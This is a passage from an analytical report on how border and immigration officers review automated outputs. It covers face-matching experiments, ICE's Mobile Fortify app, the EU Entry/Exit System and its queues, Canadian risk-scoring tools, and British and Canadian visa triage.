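These experiments suggest that an agency with a very accurate system faces an awkward choice, because officers who review its answers may make the results less accurate. An officer improves on the system's accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. In the 2024 experiment, participants corrected about 55% of the system's errors but overturned about one in 15 of its correct answers. At that correction rate, an officer supervising a 95% accurate system would lower its accuracy if she overturned more than about one correct answer in 35. If the system were 99.9% accurate, the limit would be about one in 1,800.

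Most people in these experiments would have scored higher if they had accepted every answer the system gave, so an agency that judged its officers by average accuracy would tell them to do that. But an officer who accepts every answer catches none of the system's errors and therefore adds nothing to the check. As systems improve, their errors become rarer and so harder to notice, while the case for deferring gets stronger.

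Average accuracy is the wrong measure for border checks because it treats all errors as equal. Sending a genuine traveller to a staffed desk delays them by a few minutes, while admitting an impostor could do much more harm. An officer who sends 100 genuine travellers to the desk and catches one impostor lowers average accuracy, but she may be doing what the agency wants. The agency needs to count the two errors separately and decide how many needless desk checks it will accept to catch one impostor.

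Having officers and the system judge separately could preserve some of the benefit of a human check. Fysh and Bindemann cite research that achieved near-perfect accuracy by combining the independent decisions of people and algorithms. At a gate, officers would have to judge every traveller before seeing the system's result, which takes time. The European Union's AI Act requires a second reviewer for some biometric matches, but this does not add an independent judgement if both reviewers see the system's result first.

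Officers would have less work if they received only the cases in which the system was uncertain. The EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026), a summary of research on forged passport photographs, recommends this for detecting morphs, which blend two faces so that both people can use the document. But the officers would then receive the difficult cases. In the study it describes, with 572 participants, border guards who could compare the document photograph with a trusted live picture averaged 64.7% accuracy and face-comparison experts 72.6%, where guessing would give 50%. There would also be no human check on cases in which the system was confident but wrong.

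Selecting people for the work might help more than training them. In the 2024 experiment, 15 of the 160 participants scored 100% with the system's help, accepting all its correct answers and correcting both errors. Some of them were probably lucky, since there were only two errors to correct, so an agency would need a longer test to choose staff reliably.

### Mobile Fortify and the weight of a match

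A false match can let an impostor through a passport gate, or lead immigration officers searching for people in the street to detain someone who has done nothing wrong. Since May 2025, officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have used a phone app, Mobile Fortify, for such searches. According to the *AI Use Case Inventory* of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, the app sends photographs of faces, fingerprints or identity documents to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another DHS agency. CBP's systems return possible matches with biographical information.

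The size of the databases makes chance resemblances more likely. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the app draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images. If a search covered them all and the software wrongly matched strangers only once in 100 million comparisons, the search would still return about 12 wrong images on average.

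Accounts conflict on how much weight officers should give a match. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said that ICE officials had called an apparent match a "definitive" determination of a person's status. In a statement reprinted by Common Dreams, he said they had also told lawmakers that an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as an alien. This is his account of what officials said, not a published ICE instruction. A coalition letter from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, EPIC (2025), contrasts the reported position with CBP's practice of checking federal identity documents when it has a problem with a match.

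DHS describes a much weaker role for the app. In June 2026, La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes* reported the department's position that the results are advisory and are not the sole or principal basis for enforcement. Officers must confirm them through established procedures and additional information. A spokeswoman had earlier defended Mobile Fortify to reporters as a "lawful law-enforcement tool" that supports accurate identity and immigration-status checks. The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology* reports officials' claims that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times, and that it had sped up arrests and reduced detentions of people with legal status. The article gives no figures for the last two claims.

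The rule may have changed after officials spoke to lawmakers, or officers may have heard something different from the department's public position. The department's inventory adds to the confusion by listing Mobile Fortify as "high-impact". Federal policy defines this category as AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety (Froude, 2026, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*), but DHS says that the app's results are not a principal basis for enforcement. The department may have kept the label as a precaution, since the policy also presumes that some uses are high-impact. In the 2025 inventory, testing, operator training, monitoring, a fail-safe and an appeal process were still "in progress", although the app was already in use.

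A CBP official's testimony illustrates why confirmation matters. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that the app returned two different names, both wrong, for a woman whom officers had detained in Oregon. The second scan alerted the officers to a problem that a single wrong name would not have revealed.

A match can also clear someone whom officers have detained by mistake. IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech* describes Jesus Gutiérrez, a US citizen in Chicago who was not carrying physical identification. By his account, agents handcuffed him and accepted that he was telling the truth only after scanning his face. They released him after about an hour.

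An ICE privacy document from September 2025 describes a version of the facial recognition app for local police working under ICE authority. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* reports that an officer would photograph a person and receive a text message with either an instruction not to detain the person under ICE's authority or a reference code for obtaining more information from ICE. An officer who receives only this message has no score showing how certain the system was and no second photograph to compare with the person.

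## Automated checks at border crossings in Europe and Canada

The European Union's Entry/Exit System (EES) is a database of non-EU nationals who make short visits to the Schengen area, the 29 European countries that have largely abolished checks at their shared borders. It replaces passport stamps with a digital record of each entry and exit, linked to the traveller's face and fingerprints. Countries began using it in stages on 12 October 2025. The EU explained in its rules for the phased start that launching every function at every crossing at once would endanger both the system and the flow of passengers. According to *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026* (Wahl, 2026), the system has been fully operational at all external Schengen borders since 10 April 2026, and guards no longer need to stamp passports.

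### What replaced the stamp

Most of these visitors may spend up to 90 days in the area in any 180-day period. Guards used to find the dates of earlier trips from passport stamps and add up the days. A visitor who had spent 40 of the past 180 days in Spain and 30 in Italy had 20 left, but a guard could work this out only if every stamp was present and legible. The EES adds up the days automatically.

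| Task | With passport stamps | With the EES |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm identity | Guard compares the traveller with the passport photograph | Guard or kiosk records face and fingerprints on the first visit; the system checks the traveller against that file on later visits |
| Check the passport and watchlists | Guard scans the passport and reads any alerts | Largely unchanged |
| Work out the remaining stay | Guard finds the stamps and counts the days | Guard reads the system's calculation |
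| Record the crossing | Guard stamps the passport | Guard confirms a digital entry or exit record |
| Resolve problems | Guard asks about missing or illegible stamps | Guard investigates false overstay flags, failed matches and missing or duplicate files |

Later visits should be quicker than the first. Biometric Update's *Frontex warns EES border queues could persist for another two years* reports that travellers have to register their biometrics only once every three years. But many crossings have collected them at every entry since the EES fully launched.

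The new work consists of collecting data and checking outputs. Collecting fingerprints takes time for almost everyone who registers, even if the system never produces a useful warning. Checking an output takes little time when the system reports a match and enough remaining days. It can take much longer when the guard has reason to doubt the result, but this should happen to far fewer travellers. An agency could reduce the time spent collecting data with better kiosks or by letting people register before they travel. The time spent checking outputs depends more on how often the records are wrong and what evidence the guard can consult.

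The system also gives guards information that stamps could not. Wahl describes a case in Romania where authorities discovered that a person was trying to travel under two identities and had already been refused entry several times. A guard looking at a clean passport would probably have missed this.

### When the record is wrong

The automatic calculation is only as accurate as the records of entries and exits. If a visitor arrives on 1 June and leaves ten days later, but her exit is not recorded, the system will continue to count the days, and from 30 August she will appear to have overstayed.

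Head Topics' *EU Entry/Exit System Fails to Record Rome Exit, Causing 2.5-Hour Brussels Queue* describes an Australian traveller whose departure from Rome in June was missing from the system. As a result, the EU's website indicated that he had exceeded his 90 days. He could ask the Italian police for a correction, but this could take 30 days and his next trip was a week away. He took old boarding passes, itineraries and American border records to Brussels, where an officer corrected the file. The article is a republished personal account, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors occur, but it shows how much evidence a guard might have to examine to correct one.

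A guard makes a commission error by refusing entry because of a false overstay flag, despite credible tickets showing that the traveller left. According to the same article, Italian authorities sent British travellers home because of incorrect overstay records, but it gives no number. These cases would be automation bias only if guards ignored contrary evidence, and the article does not establish whether they did or had none to consider.

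Duplicate files can also cause omission errors. If a traveller has two files, each may contain only some of her visits, so a guard who opens one may see more remaining days than she has. CAPA's *ACI EUROPE and A4E call for 'immediate' EES operational changes* summarises a plan in which the airports' and airlines' associations ask authorities to prevent duplicate profiles and eliminate "double verification". Neither request comes with a count of the travellers affected.

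Other faults make guards repeat work. Gibraltar Chronicle's *Nine countries delay full EES checks amid technical problems* relays a Sunday Times report that some countries were collecting biometrics that never reached the central database. Elsewhere, officers could not open existing files and had to register travellers again. A failed match may also require another photograph or fingerprint scan, and the guard may then have to compare the faces herself, which people often do poorly.

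The published counts of refusals do not show how well guards handle these problems. In eu-LISA's *Carriers Working Group of 14 April 2026* (2026), a meeting summary from the agency that runs the central database, the European Commission reported more than 52 million entries and exits and over 27,000 refusals of entry, or about one refusal for every 1,900 recorded crossings. The Commission said that more than 700 of the people refused posed a security risk. Guards refused people before the EES existed, so some of these refusals would have happened anyway. The total also includes any mistaken refusals, which make the system look more effective than it is. The Commission later cited nearly 44,000 refusals, according to Biometric Update's *EES faces fresh political pressure despite security gains*, but that total has the same limitations.

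### How much longer a check takes

During the phased rollout, ACI Europe, the association of European airports, said that registration had increased processing times by up to 70% and led to waits of up to three hours at peak times, according to International Airport Review. These figures are maximums, not averages, and airports want more freedom to suspend the system, though they also have direct experience of the queues.

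Other estimates are higher. The Brussels Times' *Brussels Airport to get extra passport checkpoints to reduce waiting times* reports that processing took two to three times as long for arriving visa passengers during the morning peak. Corry (2026), in *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire*, reports a rise from 20 to 90 seconds per passenger, which would be a 350% increase, five times the airports' maximum. Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they probably describe different travellers and different parts of the check.

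The Commission has cited an average of 70 seconds per registration, according to a press release from the airline association Airlines for Europe (A4E). Whether this is slow depends on whether the 70 seconds cover the whole check. If they do, the check is not much longer than a one-minute check with stamps. If registration is added to a 60-second check, the total is 130 seconds. The average also does not measure how long checks take for travellers whose existing files the guard can't open.

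The Commission and the industry disagree about whether the system works partly because they are describing different things. In a meeting summary from May, eu-LISA (2026) records the Commission's assessment that the central system was stable, with no major issues. But a central database can run without interruption while an airport kiosk is broken or a national system fails to send it fingerprints. In ACI EUROPE's *Airports and airlines call for immediate Schengen Entry/Exit System (EES) review*, industry leaders had already complained in February that passengers' experience did not match EU institutions' belief that the system was working well.

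*European airports urge EES suspension as delays hit five hours* (Lilley, 2026) reports that the EU also blamed tightly packed flight schedules for the delays. According to EMN Belgium's *European Commission rejects calls to suspend the Entry/Exit System*, the Commission acknowledged difficulties at around 20 crossing points but refused to suspend the system for the summer. Those 20 are little more than 1% of Europe's checkpoints, which number about 1,700, but the share of travellers affected could be much larger if they include major airports and ports.

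### From seconds to hours

A small increase in processing time can produce a long queue, because each delay also affects everyone behind. Suppose ten booths receive 500 travellers an hour and each check takes 60 seconds. The booths can handle 600 travellers an hour, so they keep up. If each check takes 70% longer, or 102 seconds, they can handle only about 353, and the queue grows by about 147 people an hour. After three hours, about 440 people are waiting, and someone who joins the end will wait about 75 minutes.

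| Seconds per traveller | Travellers handled per hour | Queue after three hours | Wait for the last to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 600 | None | None |
| 72 | 500 | None | None |
| 90 | 400 | 300 | 45 minutes |
| 102 | 353 | About 440 | About 75 minutes |
| 108 | 333 | 500 | 90 minutes |

In this example, checks can take up to 72 seconds without causing a lasting queue, because the booths have spare capacity. Beyond that, every additional second makes the queue grow faster. In practice, queues would start to form at shorter check times, since passengers arrive in groups and some booths close for breaks or faults.

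Flight schedules affect waiting times, as the EU argues. If 1,000 people arrived evenly over one hour, the last would wait 40 minutes even with 60-second checks. With 102-second checks, the last would wait about 110 minutes. Airlines could reduce the queue by spreading out their flights, but the longer check would still account for most of the wait.

The calculation also helps reconcile reports of very long waits with more reassuring surveys. *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks* (Liang, 2026) reports industry claims of waits between two and five hours, but also cites a survey by the British travel association ABTA in which 87% of people who had used the system reported delays of under an hour. In the 102-second example, about 80% of passengers would wait less than an hour, even though the last would wait 75 minutes. Most people surveyed can therefore report tolerable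 delays even at an airport with serious peak queues.

Increasing the number of booths to 15 would solve the problem in the example. They could handle about 529 travellers an hour at 102 seconds each, but the border authority would need 50% more guards. Brussels Airport planned to open eight more staffed positions for arriving passengers in December 2026, bringing the total to 20. It also reported that some travellers who used to pass through automated gates now had to queue for a staffed desk, so more people were using the desks and each took longer to process.

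Checking doubtful outputs adds less time on average than collecting biometrics, but it can still lengthen a queue that is already growing. If one traveller in 100 has a false flag that takes ten minutes to resolve, the average check rises from 102 to 108 seconds, and the wait after three hours rises from 75 to 90 minutes. A guard looking through boarding passes can see the people waiting, but not the consequences of a wrong decision.

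Queue pressure is more likely to make guards defer to the system when its output is reassuring. If the screen shows a match and enough remaining days, a guard can accept the result without spending extra time, but questioning it delays everyone. Guards under pressure will not necessarily follow a false overstay flag. Letting the traveller through may be quicker, since refusing entry requires its own paperwork and usually a second officer.

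### Suspending the checks

Countries responded to the queues by switching off parts of the system. Euronews (2026) reports that Lisbon Airport suspended the EES for three months in December 2025, after "serious deficiencies" at border control and waits that reportedly reached seven hours. From 10 April, countries could partly suspend it for another 90 days where necessary, and for 60 more if fewer than 80% of the records taken before the full launch contained biometric data. A Commission spokesman, Markus Lammert, defended these arrangements by saying that such a large system was complex to introduce. He also told The Local (2026) that they were not an extension of the phased rollout.

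During a partial suspension, guards still scan passports and record entries but do not collect biometrics. Croatia's interior ministry said such a suspension can last up to six hours when traffic is exceptional. Suspensions apply to particular crossings rather than nationalities, which Greek and European authorities had to clarify after Greek officials announced an exemption for British visitors. A guard's routine may therefore change during a shift, and travellers may arrive expecting a different procedure.

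These suspensions provide some evidence of how much delay biometric collection causes, but it is hard to interpret. When the phased rollout ended, A4E reported waits of two to three hours at peak times despite extensive use of partial suspension. One flight to the UK was missing 51 passengers at departure. Skipping fingerprints and photographs should have removed the delay if they caused all of it, but the remaining steps may have been slow, there may have been too few guards, or authorities may have suspended collection only after long queues had formed. A trial that switched biometric collection on and off at matched times could separate these causes.

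Full suspension did not prevent long waits either. A4E (2026) stated in March that waits regularly reached two hours at peak times, although most airports had used both partial and full suspension. By then countries had to register half of eligible travellers, so the increased workload is a plausible cause. However, the statement does not compare waits during hours with and without the system.

A suspension also postpones work, because travellers who enter without giving biometrics must give them to a guard on a later visit. Frontex's deputy executive director, Uku Särekanno, expected the situation to stabilise "in one or two years", because first enrolment is the hardest part. That forecast is reasonable if most returning travellers already have a usable file, but it becomes less certain if suspensions leave files incomplete or faults make guards repeat registrations. The earliest registrations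 will also begin to expire three years after the launch.

The summer arrangements ended on 6 September 2026. Corry reports queues of 150 minutes in Prague and 41 minutes in Paris on the first day of full enforcement. Soon afterwards, Liang (2026) reported in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* that Brussels had informally allowed nine countries to delay full checks with no end date. They were France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Greece, Malta, Portugal, Italy and Switzerland. The Commission declined to comment. The EES was therefore fully operational by law, but guards in several of the busiest countries reportedly did not have to apply it in full.

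In July, ACI EUROPE's *Open Letter to President of The European Commission* asked for complete suspension whenever passenger numbers exceeded capacity. On 12 October, ACI EUROPE and A4E asked for partial suspension to return as a permanent option. *Sector turístico pide suspender la recogida de datos biométricos en las fronteras* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that a broad tourism alliance repeated the demand for partial suspension in November. The alliance blamed unreliable technology and shortages of staff and equipment, and it expected stricter enforcement from January 2027. On 2 December, *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says* (Cudahy, 2026) reported that the industry still considered the waits unacceptable.

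### ETIAS and work before the journey

The EU also plans to check visa-exempt visitors before they travel. They will apply online to the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), and software will compare their answers with security and migration databases, a watchlist and a set of risk rules. If it finds nothing, it will grant the authorisation automatically. If it finds a possible match, called a hit, officials in a central unit at Frontex will check whether the record concerns the applicant. If it does, or if they are still unsure, a national unit will examine the application and decide.

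At an assumed hit rate of 3%, a million applications would produce 30,000 hits. If each took 20 minutes to resolve, officials would need 10,000 hours. Border guards might then have fewer unexpected cases at the desk, but other officials would have done part of the work earlier. Those officials would see only applications with a hit, so they would be unlikely to notice a dangerous applicant whom the software had cleared.

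ETIAS has not started. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported in August that the EU had postponed it indefinitely, after planning a launch in late 2026. UNIAN's *ЄС досі не визначився з датою запуску системи платного в'їзду ETIAS* (2026) reported that there was still no date on 19 October. The article links the delay to the strain of introducing the EES and to unfinished technical work on ETIAS, but notes that the EU had given no official reason. Applications will be voluntary for at least the first six months after launch, so the number of hits in that period may be a poor guide to the later workload.

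### Canadian kiosks and rejected referrals

At Canadian airports, travellers scan their passports at a kiosk, answer questions about their trip and goods, and take the printed receipt to an officer. The kiosk can refer a traveller to secondary inspection, but the officer may decide the inspection is unnecessary. Reportedly, kiosks generated most such referrals and officers overruled about six in ten. Both claims are weak evidence unless the border agency's own counts support them.

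*Evaluation of travellers processing through a GBA+ lens*, by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA), examined whether the agency's processing treated groups of travellers differently. It found that one group was more likely to be selectively referred for a customs examination when arriving by air, but the public version withholds the group's identity. It also reported that data limitations and poorly integrated systems prevented some assessments.

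If the six-in-ten figure is right, officers were not simply obeying the kiosks. Many people in the face-matching experiments did follow wrong labels, and the difference may come from the type of output. A kiosk may refer a traveller because of an answer about food or cash, which an officer can resolve with one question. The reason for a disputed face match is much harder to find. An override rate for kiosks is therefore a poor guide to how officers will treat a less transparent tool.

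Like any override rate, the figure does not show that officers were right. An officer who rejects most of a kiosk's warnings could also still be prone to omission errors if she almost always trusts the kiosk when it gives no warning.

The amount of wasted work depends on when officers reject the referral. Suppose that kiosks refer 1,000 travellers and officers overrule 600 of the referrals. Those 600 take ten hours of officers' time if each is overruled at the exit after a one-minute conversation, but 250 hours if officers in the secondary area first spend 25 minutes with each traveller. Managers can't tell from a count of overrides that combines the two whether they have a minor nuisance or a serious staffing problem.

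Frequent false alarms may also make officers less attentive to the next one. If most referrals are needless, releasing people quickly is sensible, but it can become algorithm aversion if officers start to reject well-founded referrals too. The agency could test for this by inspecting a random sample of travellers whose referrals officers had overruled. If inspections found violations in 30 of 600 cases, the agency could estimate that officers miss violations in 5% of the referrals they overrule, and weigh that against the time they save.

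### The Traveller Compliance Indicator

Canada is also introducing the Traveller Compliance Indicator, a tool the CBSA built in-house to predict which travellers are likely to break border rules. The tool combines information already held in several systems and flags higher-risk travellers in real time, according to CP24's *Border agency expands use of tool to identify 'higher-risk travellers'* (2025). Moving2Canada, a website for immigrants, reports that the agency based the tool on five years of traveller data.

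CIC News' *Travellers to Canada face AI screening* (2025) describes the tool's output as a "compliance score" that helps officers decide whether to refer a traveller or goods for secondary examination. The tool was in use at six land crossings, which the government had not identified. The agency planned to extend it to every land crossing by late 2027, and then to airports and seaports. Moving2Canada puts the tool's cost at $15.3 million, plus about $700,000 a year for maintenance.

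An officer's decision depends partly on how the tool displays its result. In the London face-matching experiment, people who saw only a verdict leaned more towards "match" than people who saw a score. The experiment is an imperfect guide to compliance scores, because an officer can check a face-match score by comparing the two pictures. A compliance score predicts behaviour from many past records, and the officer may find little evidence against it by looking at the traveller in the car. Unless the screen also gives the reasons for the score, the officer may not know what to ask.

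The agency says the tool will process travellers more efficiently and reduce unnecessary inspections, making most crossings faster. That is plausible, but the saving depends mainly on how many people officers send to secondary inspection. If officers spend five extra seconds reading each score, they spend about 14 more hours on every 10,000 travellers. If each secondary inspection lasts 25 minutes, the tool must prevent at least 34 of them to save any time. If it prevents 100, officers save about 28 hours overall. If it leads them to refer more people, their workload increases, though the agency may think this worthwhile if they find more violations.

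When violations are rare, a flag is less likely to be correct. If 100 of those 10,000 travellers had broken a rule and the tool flagged 500 people, including 50 of the violators, only one flag in ten would be correct. That is still ten times better than choosing people at random, but officers who followed every flag would inspect 450 people who had done nothing wrong. The other 50 violators would not be flagged. An officer who overruled most flags could therefore be using the tool sensibly.

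The historical data may also reflect officers' past habits in choosing whom to search. Officers usually discover violations only among people they inspect. If they have searched drivers from one community more often, they will have found more violations there, even if its members offend no more than anyone else. A model trained on those results could send officers back to the same people, and its referrals could look like independent evidence for suspicions the officers already held. Whether this happens depends on which outcomes the agency used to train the model and how it corrected for past referrals.

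Critics have raised related concerns about fairness, transparency and the effect of mistakes on people without secure immigration status. In *Crossing the Line?*, the Canadian immigration lawyer Bellissimo (2025) compares the indicator with New Zealand's early use of risk scores in immigration. That programme led to a public backlash and policy reform, and New Zealand later created an Algorithm Charter for government. The comparison is a reason to examine the Canadian tool more closely, but it does not show that the tool has the same faults.

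Poor records would make that scrutiny difficult. In its *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)*, Canada's national security review agency (NSIRA) examined a separate programme that sorts air passengers before they arrive. It found that the CBSA's use of passenger data complied with the Customs Act, but that the agency did not document its triage well enough to verify compliance with other restrictions. A scoring tool could make documentation easier by saving each score automatically, but reviewers would also need to know what the officer decided and what any inspection found.

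The CBSA does not appear to have published results from the six crossings or an assessment of the tool's impact. Public figures cover its cost and planned expansion, but not how often it is wrong or whether it saves officers time. Before expanding it, the agency could ask officers to assess a random sample of travellers without seeing the score, and compare their referrals with those of officers who see it. It could also inspect a small random sample of travellers with low-risk scores. Those inspections would take time and inconvenience innocent travellers, but without them the agency would have little chance of learning whom the tool misses. Canada's immigration department faces a similar problem with visa applications, which it sorts before an officer reads them.

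## Sorting visa applications before an officer reads them

Visa officers work to daily targets rather than with a queue of travellers in front of them, and a tool that sorts applications before they read them can affect how much time each applicant gets. The United Kingdom and Canada have both used such tools. British officers saw a colour rating of each applicant's risk. The Canadian tool approves part of the easiest applications itself and gives officers little information about how it sorted the rest.

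### Green, amber and red

From 2015, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, put visa applications through a database called the Streaming Tool. *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020), by the borders inspector, describes how the tool scored the applicant's nationality and details such as occupation, sponsor, age, travel history and reason for travel. It also used a year of data on "immigration harm" linked to groups of applicants. The combined scores produced a rating of green for low risk, amber for medium or red for high. An assistant entered the details and generated the rating, and an officer then considered the rated application and decided whether to grant the visa.

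The colour affected how long the officer could spend on each application. Managers expected a fully trained officer in Croydon to decide 54 green visitor applications a day, 27 amber ones or 22.5 red ones. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that allows about nine minutes for a green application, 18 for an amber one and 21 for a red one. In Manila, the target of 84.6 green applications a day left less than six minutes for each.

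The colour also affected who reviewed the decision. Officers needed a manager's approval to grant a red application. They also needed it to refuse a green one, unless further checks or adverse information had changed the assessment of the case. Following the colour required no such approval, so overriding it took extra work.

Managers had reason to look at unexpected decisions, since some would be mistakes. But the approval rule did not help them find decisions in which an officer followed a wrong rating.

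### How officers used the colours

Bolt's inspectors were confident that officers did not automatically refuse red applications. During one visit, Bolt watched an officer grant two linked red applications after checking the evidence of employment, income and purpose. Staff told him that officers granted 55% of red visitor applications from Africa. In an internal review of Indian applications, the Home Office found that officers had granted 65% of the red ones and 88% of the amber ones. The reviewers concluded that the sorting criteria "could be tighter".

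The inspectors were less sure that officers assessed every green application on its merits. Officers granted 99.5% of green visitor applications from Africa, and internal guidance said that green cases "should normally fall to be issued". That rate would be right if only one green application in 200 deserved refusal, but Bolt pointed to daily targets and limited capacity for checking quality. He recommended checks covering all three colours.

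In summer 2018, eight managers in Croydon had time for only light reviews of decisions by 45 staff. Managers there reviewed 12.9% of decisions in the first ten months of that year and overturned about 2% of those they reviewed. The published figures are not broken down by colour rating, so it is unclear how often a manager stopped an officer from overriding the tool.

Some officers told inspectors that the organisation relied too much on the tool and was "dumbing down" their role. Managers replied that the tool highlighted only known risks and that officers still had to weigh all the evidence. But staff at all four offices the inspectors visited said managers were reluctant to let them postpone decisions while they made further checks. One senior manager said document verification "slows down the decision making". Recorded forgery detections across the visa network fell from 16,280 in 2015–16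 to 6,610 in 2017–18. Part of the fall came from a decision to stop verifying documents in cases that officers would refuse anyway, so the fall does not measure how many forgeries officers missed.

In 2017, the inspectorate questioned whether the tool was becoming "a de facto decision-making tool", and the Home Office strongly disputed this. Bolt's later evidence supports the inspectorate's concern more for green applications than for red ones.

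### Past refusals and the legal challenge

The Home Office's guidance listed the standard "building blocks" of the sorting process, which included previous refusals and the share of visas granted. The Home Office did not publish how heavily it weighted them. As with the inspection records behind Canada's Traveller Compliance Indicator, using this data creates a risk that the ratings will influence decisions that are then used to support the same ratings.

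Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 100 applications from each have a fault that justifies refusal. If the tool rates the first country's applicants red and the second's green, officers might examine the red applications closely and find 90 of the faults, but find only five in the green ones. The first country would then have 18 times as many refusals, although its applicants were no worse. If the tool counted those refusals the following year, the first country would look much riskier. In reality, red applications may well have contained more faults, but refusal counts alone cannot show how much of the difference came from closer examination.

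The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a digital rights group, challenged the tool in court. According to the immigration-law site EIN, they argued that it was discriminatory and worked as a digital "hostile environment", the name for British policies intended to make life difficult for people without immigration status.

In its reply to Bolt's report, the Home Office defended the tool's use of nationality. It said that ministers had authorised a list of nationalities that officials could lawfully scrutinise more closely, and that the tool combined this list with other criteria. It accepted Bolt's recommendation to explain the tool publicly but refused to release more about the method or data, arguing that dishonest applicants could exploit the information and that publishing the list would harm relations with other countries. Bolt agreed that the Home Office was right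 to be wary of such exploitation.

EIN reports that the Home Office suspended the tool in 2020 after the legal action and introduced an "interim workflow routing solution". The legal challenge led the Home Office to change how it sorted applications, but not to stop sorting them. The suspension does not show that the old tool was unlawful. The borders inspectorate (ICIBI) later found in *An inspection of visit visa operations* that the replacement appeared to comply with equality law.

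### How Canada sorts visitor visas

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), began sorting visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018, using a separate model for each country. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026) explains that in January 2022 the department updated both models and added a third for all other countries.

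IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes how software searches applications that officers have already decided for patterns that indicate how likely an officer would be to approve a similar file. Staff turn these patterns into "if-then" rules and add others based on officers' experience. One rule might treat an application as routine if Canada has approved the applicant for a visit in the past ten years and nothing adverse is on file. Lawyers, policy specialists, officers and data analysts review the rules, which IRCC keeps secret to prevent fraud.

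The tool then uses the rules to find routine applications and approves their eligibility, meaning the applicant meets the visa requirements. An officer checks admissibility, which covers security and criminal records, and makes the final decision. She can overturn the eligibility finding if she notices a problem. The tool sorts the remaining applications by complexity, and officers assess both eligibility and admissibility themselves. The tool cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal.

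*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study, examined IRCC's impact assessment of the tool and a technical review by Canada's National Research Council. The reviewers praised the model as transparent because it used a decision tree, a series of simple questions that lead to a result. They suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) dates the technical review to 2018, so the reviewers could not have examined the model that IRCC added for other countries in 2022.

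The ban on automated refusals protects applicants from being wrongly refused by the tool, but the tool can still wrongly approve someone's eligibility. If it does and the admissibility check finds nothing, the person may get a visa without an officer ever examining the eligibility evidence closely. This is partly a risk of automating the step rather than a failure by the officer, whose main task on that file is the admissibility check.

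IRCC also tries to prevent the sorting from influencing officers. The most detailed account of these safeguards is for a separate work-permit tool, whose rules staff wrote without machine learning. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* says that the department trains officers not to let the sorting affect their decisions. The user manual describes the groups as administrative and says they provide "no guidance whatsoever on client risk level". Officers still see each application's sorting result in a spreadsheet with key information from the file. Das and colleagues report that, for visitor visas, officers receive neither the rules nor the system's analysis.

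The department also compares its tools' findings with officers' own. For visitor visas, it sends a share of automatically approved applications to officers for full review, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). The department does not appear to have published how often the officers agree with the tool.

A high rate of agreement between officers and the tool would show little, because the tool's rules select the kinds of applications that officers have usually approved. Comparing their decisions is more informative if officers do not know which files the tool has approved and if IRCC investigates the disagreements.

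### Chinook is a different tool

People often confuse this sorting with Chinook, an Excel-based tool that IRCC has also used since 2018. Chinook lets officers view condensed information from many applications in a spreadsheet and provides standard wording for refusals. IRCC says Chinook contains no artificial intelligence and does not make or recommend decisions.

Chinook could affect a decision by making some evidence easier to see than the rest. An officer who reads a bank balance in a spreadsheet may not open the letter that explains it. Immigration lawyers have raised this concern, and they also blame standard wording for refusals that seem unrelated to the applicant's evidence. Both complaints are about how an officer reads and answers an application. Triage affects which applications she receives and how much of each she must assess, so a generic refusal letter is not evidence that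 triage caused the refusal.

### What "87% faster" measures

IRCC's main evidence on speed is that the system allows non-complex applications to be "assessed for eligibility 87% faster". The figure covers only the eligibility step for those applications. The department does not say whether it measured the time officers spent or the time that passed before the eligibility finding. If the tool makes the finding alone, officers should spend no time on that step, so the figure may not measure their work.

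The phrase "87% faster" is also ambiguous. If an assessment used to take ten minutes, it could now take 1.3 minutes (87% less time) or about 5.3 minutes (87% more assessments an hour).

Even the larger reduction could have only a modest effect on the total workload. Suppose that 40 of every 100 applications are routine. Officers spend five minutes checking eligibility for each routine application and 15 for each complex one, plus five minutes checking admissibility for every applicant. The 100 applications take 1,600 minutes, of which routine eligibility checks account for only 200. Cutting the time spent on those checks by 87% therefore saves 174 minutes, or about 11% of the total.

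Public evidence on how long officers spend reviewing applications is weak. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed points to internal figures that suggest officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. An average like this could combine very short checks of routine files with longer reviews of complex ones. It does not show how long officers spend on applications they refuse.

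Some applicants in the online discussions that Das and colleagues studied reported waiting many months, including one who received a decision after 270 days. Shortening the officer's task by ten minutes would make almost no direct difference to a wait that long. The wait falls only if officers use the time they save to decide more applications and the number of new applications does not rise to match.

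Processing routine files faster can also widen the gap between applicants' waits. In *Examine Differential Outcomes in Processing Times* (2023), IRCC acknowledges a finding by Canada's Auditor General that spousal applications not streamlined by a similar tool faced unduly long processing times. IRCC replied that the tool did not put anyone on hold or give routine applications priority, and that complex cases often needed extra work.

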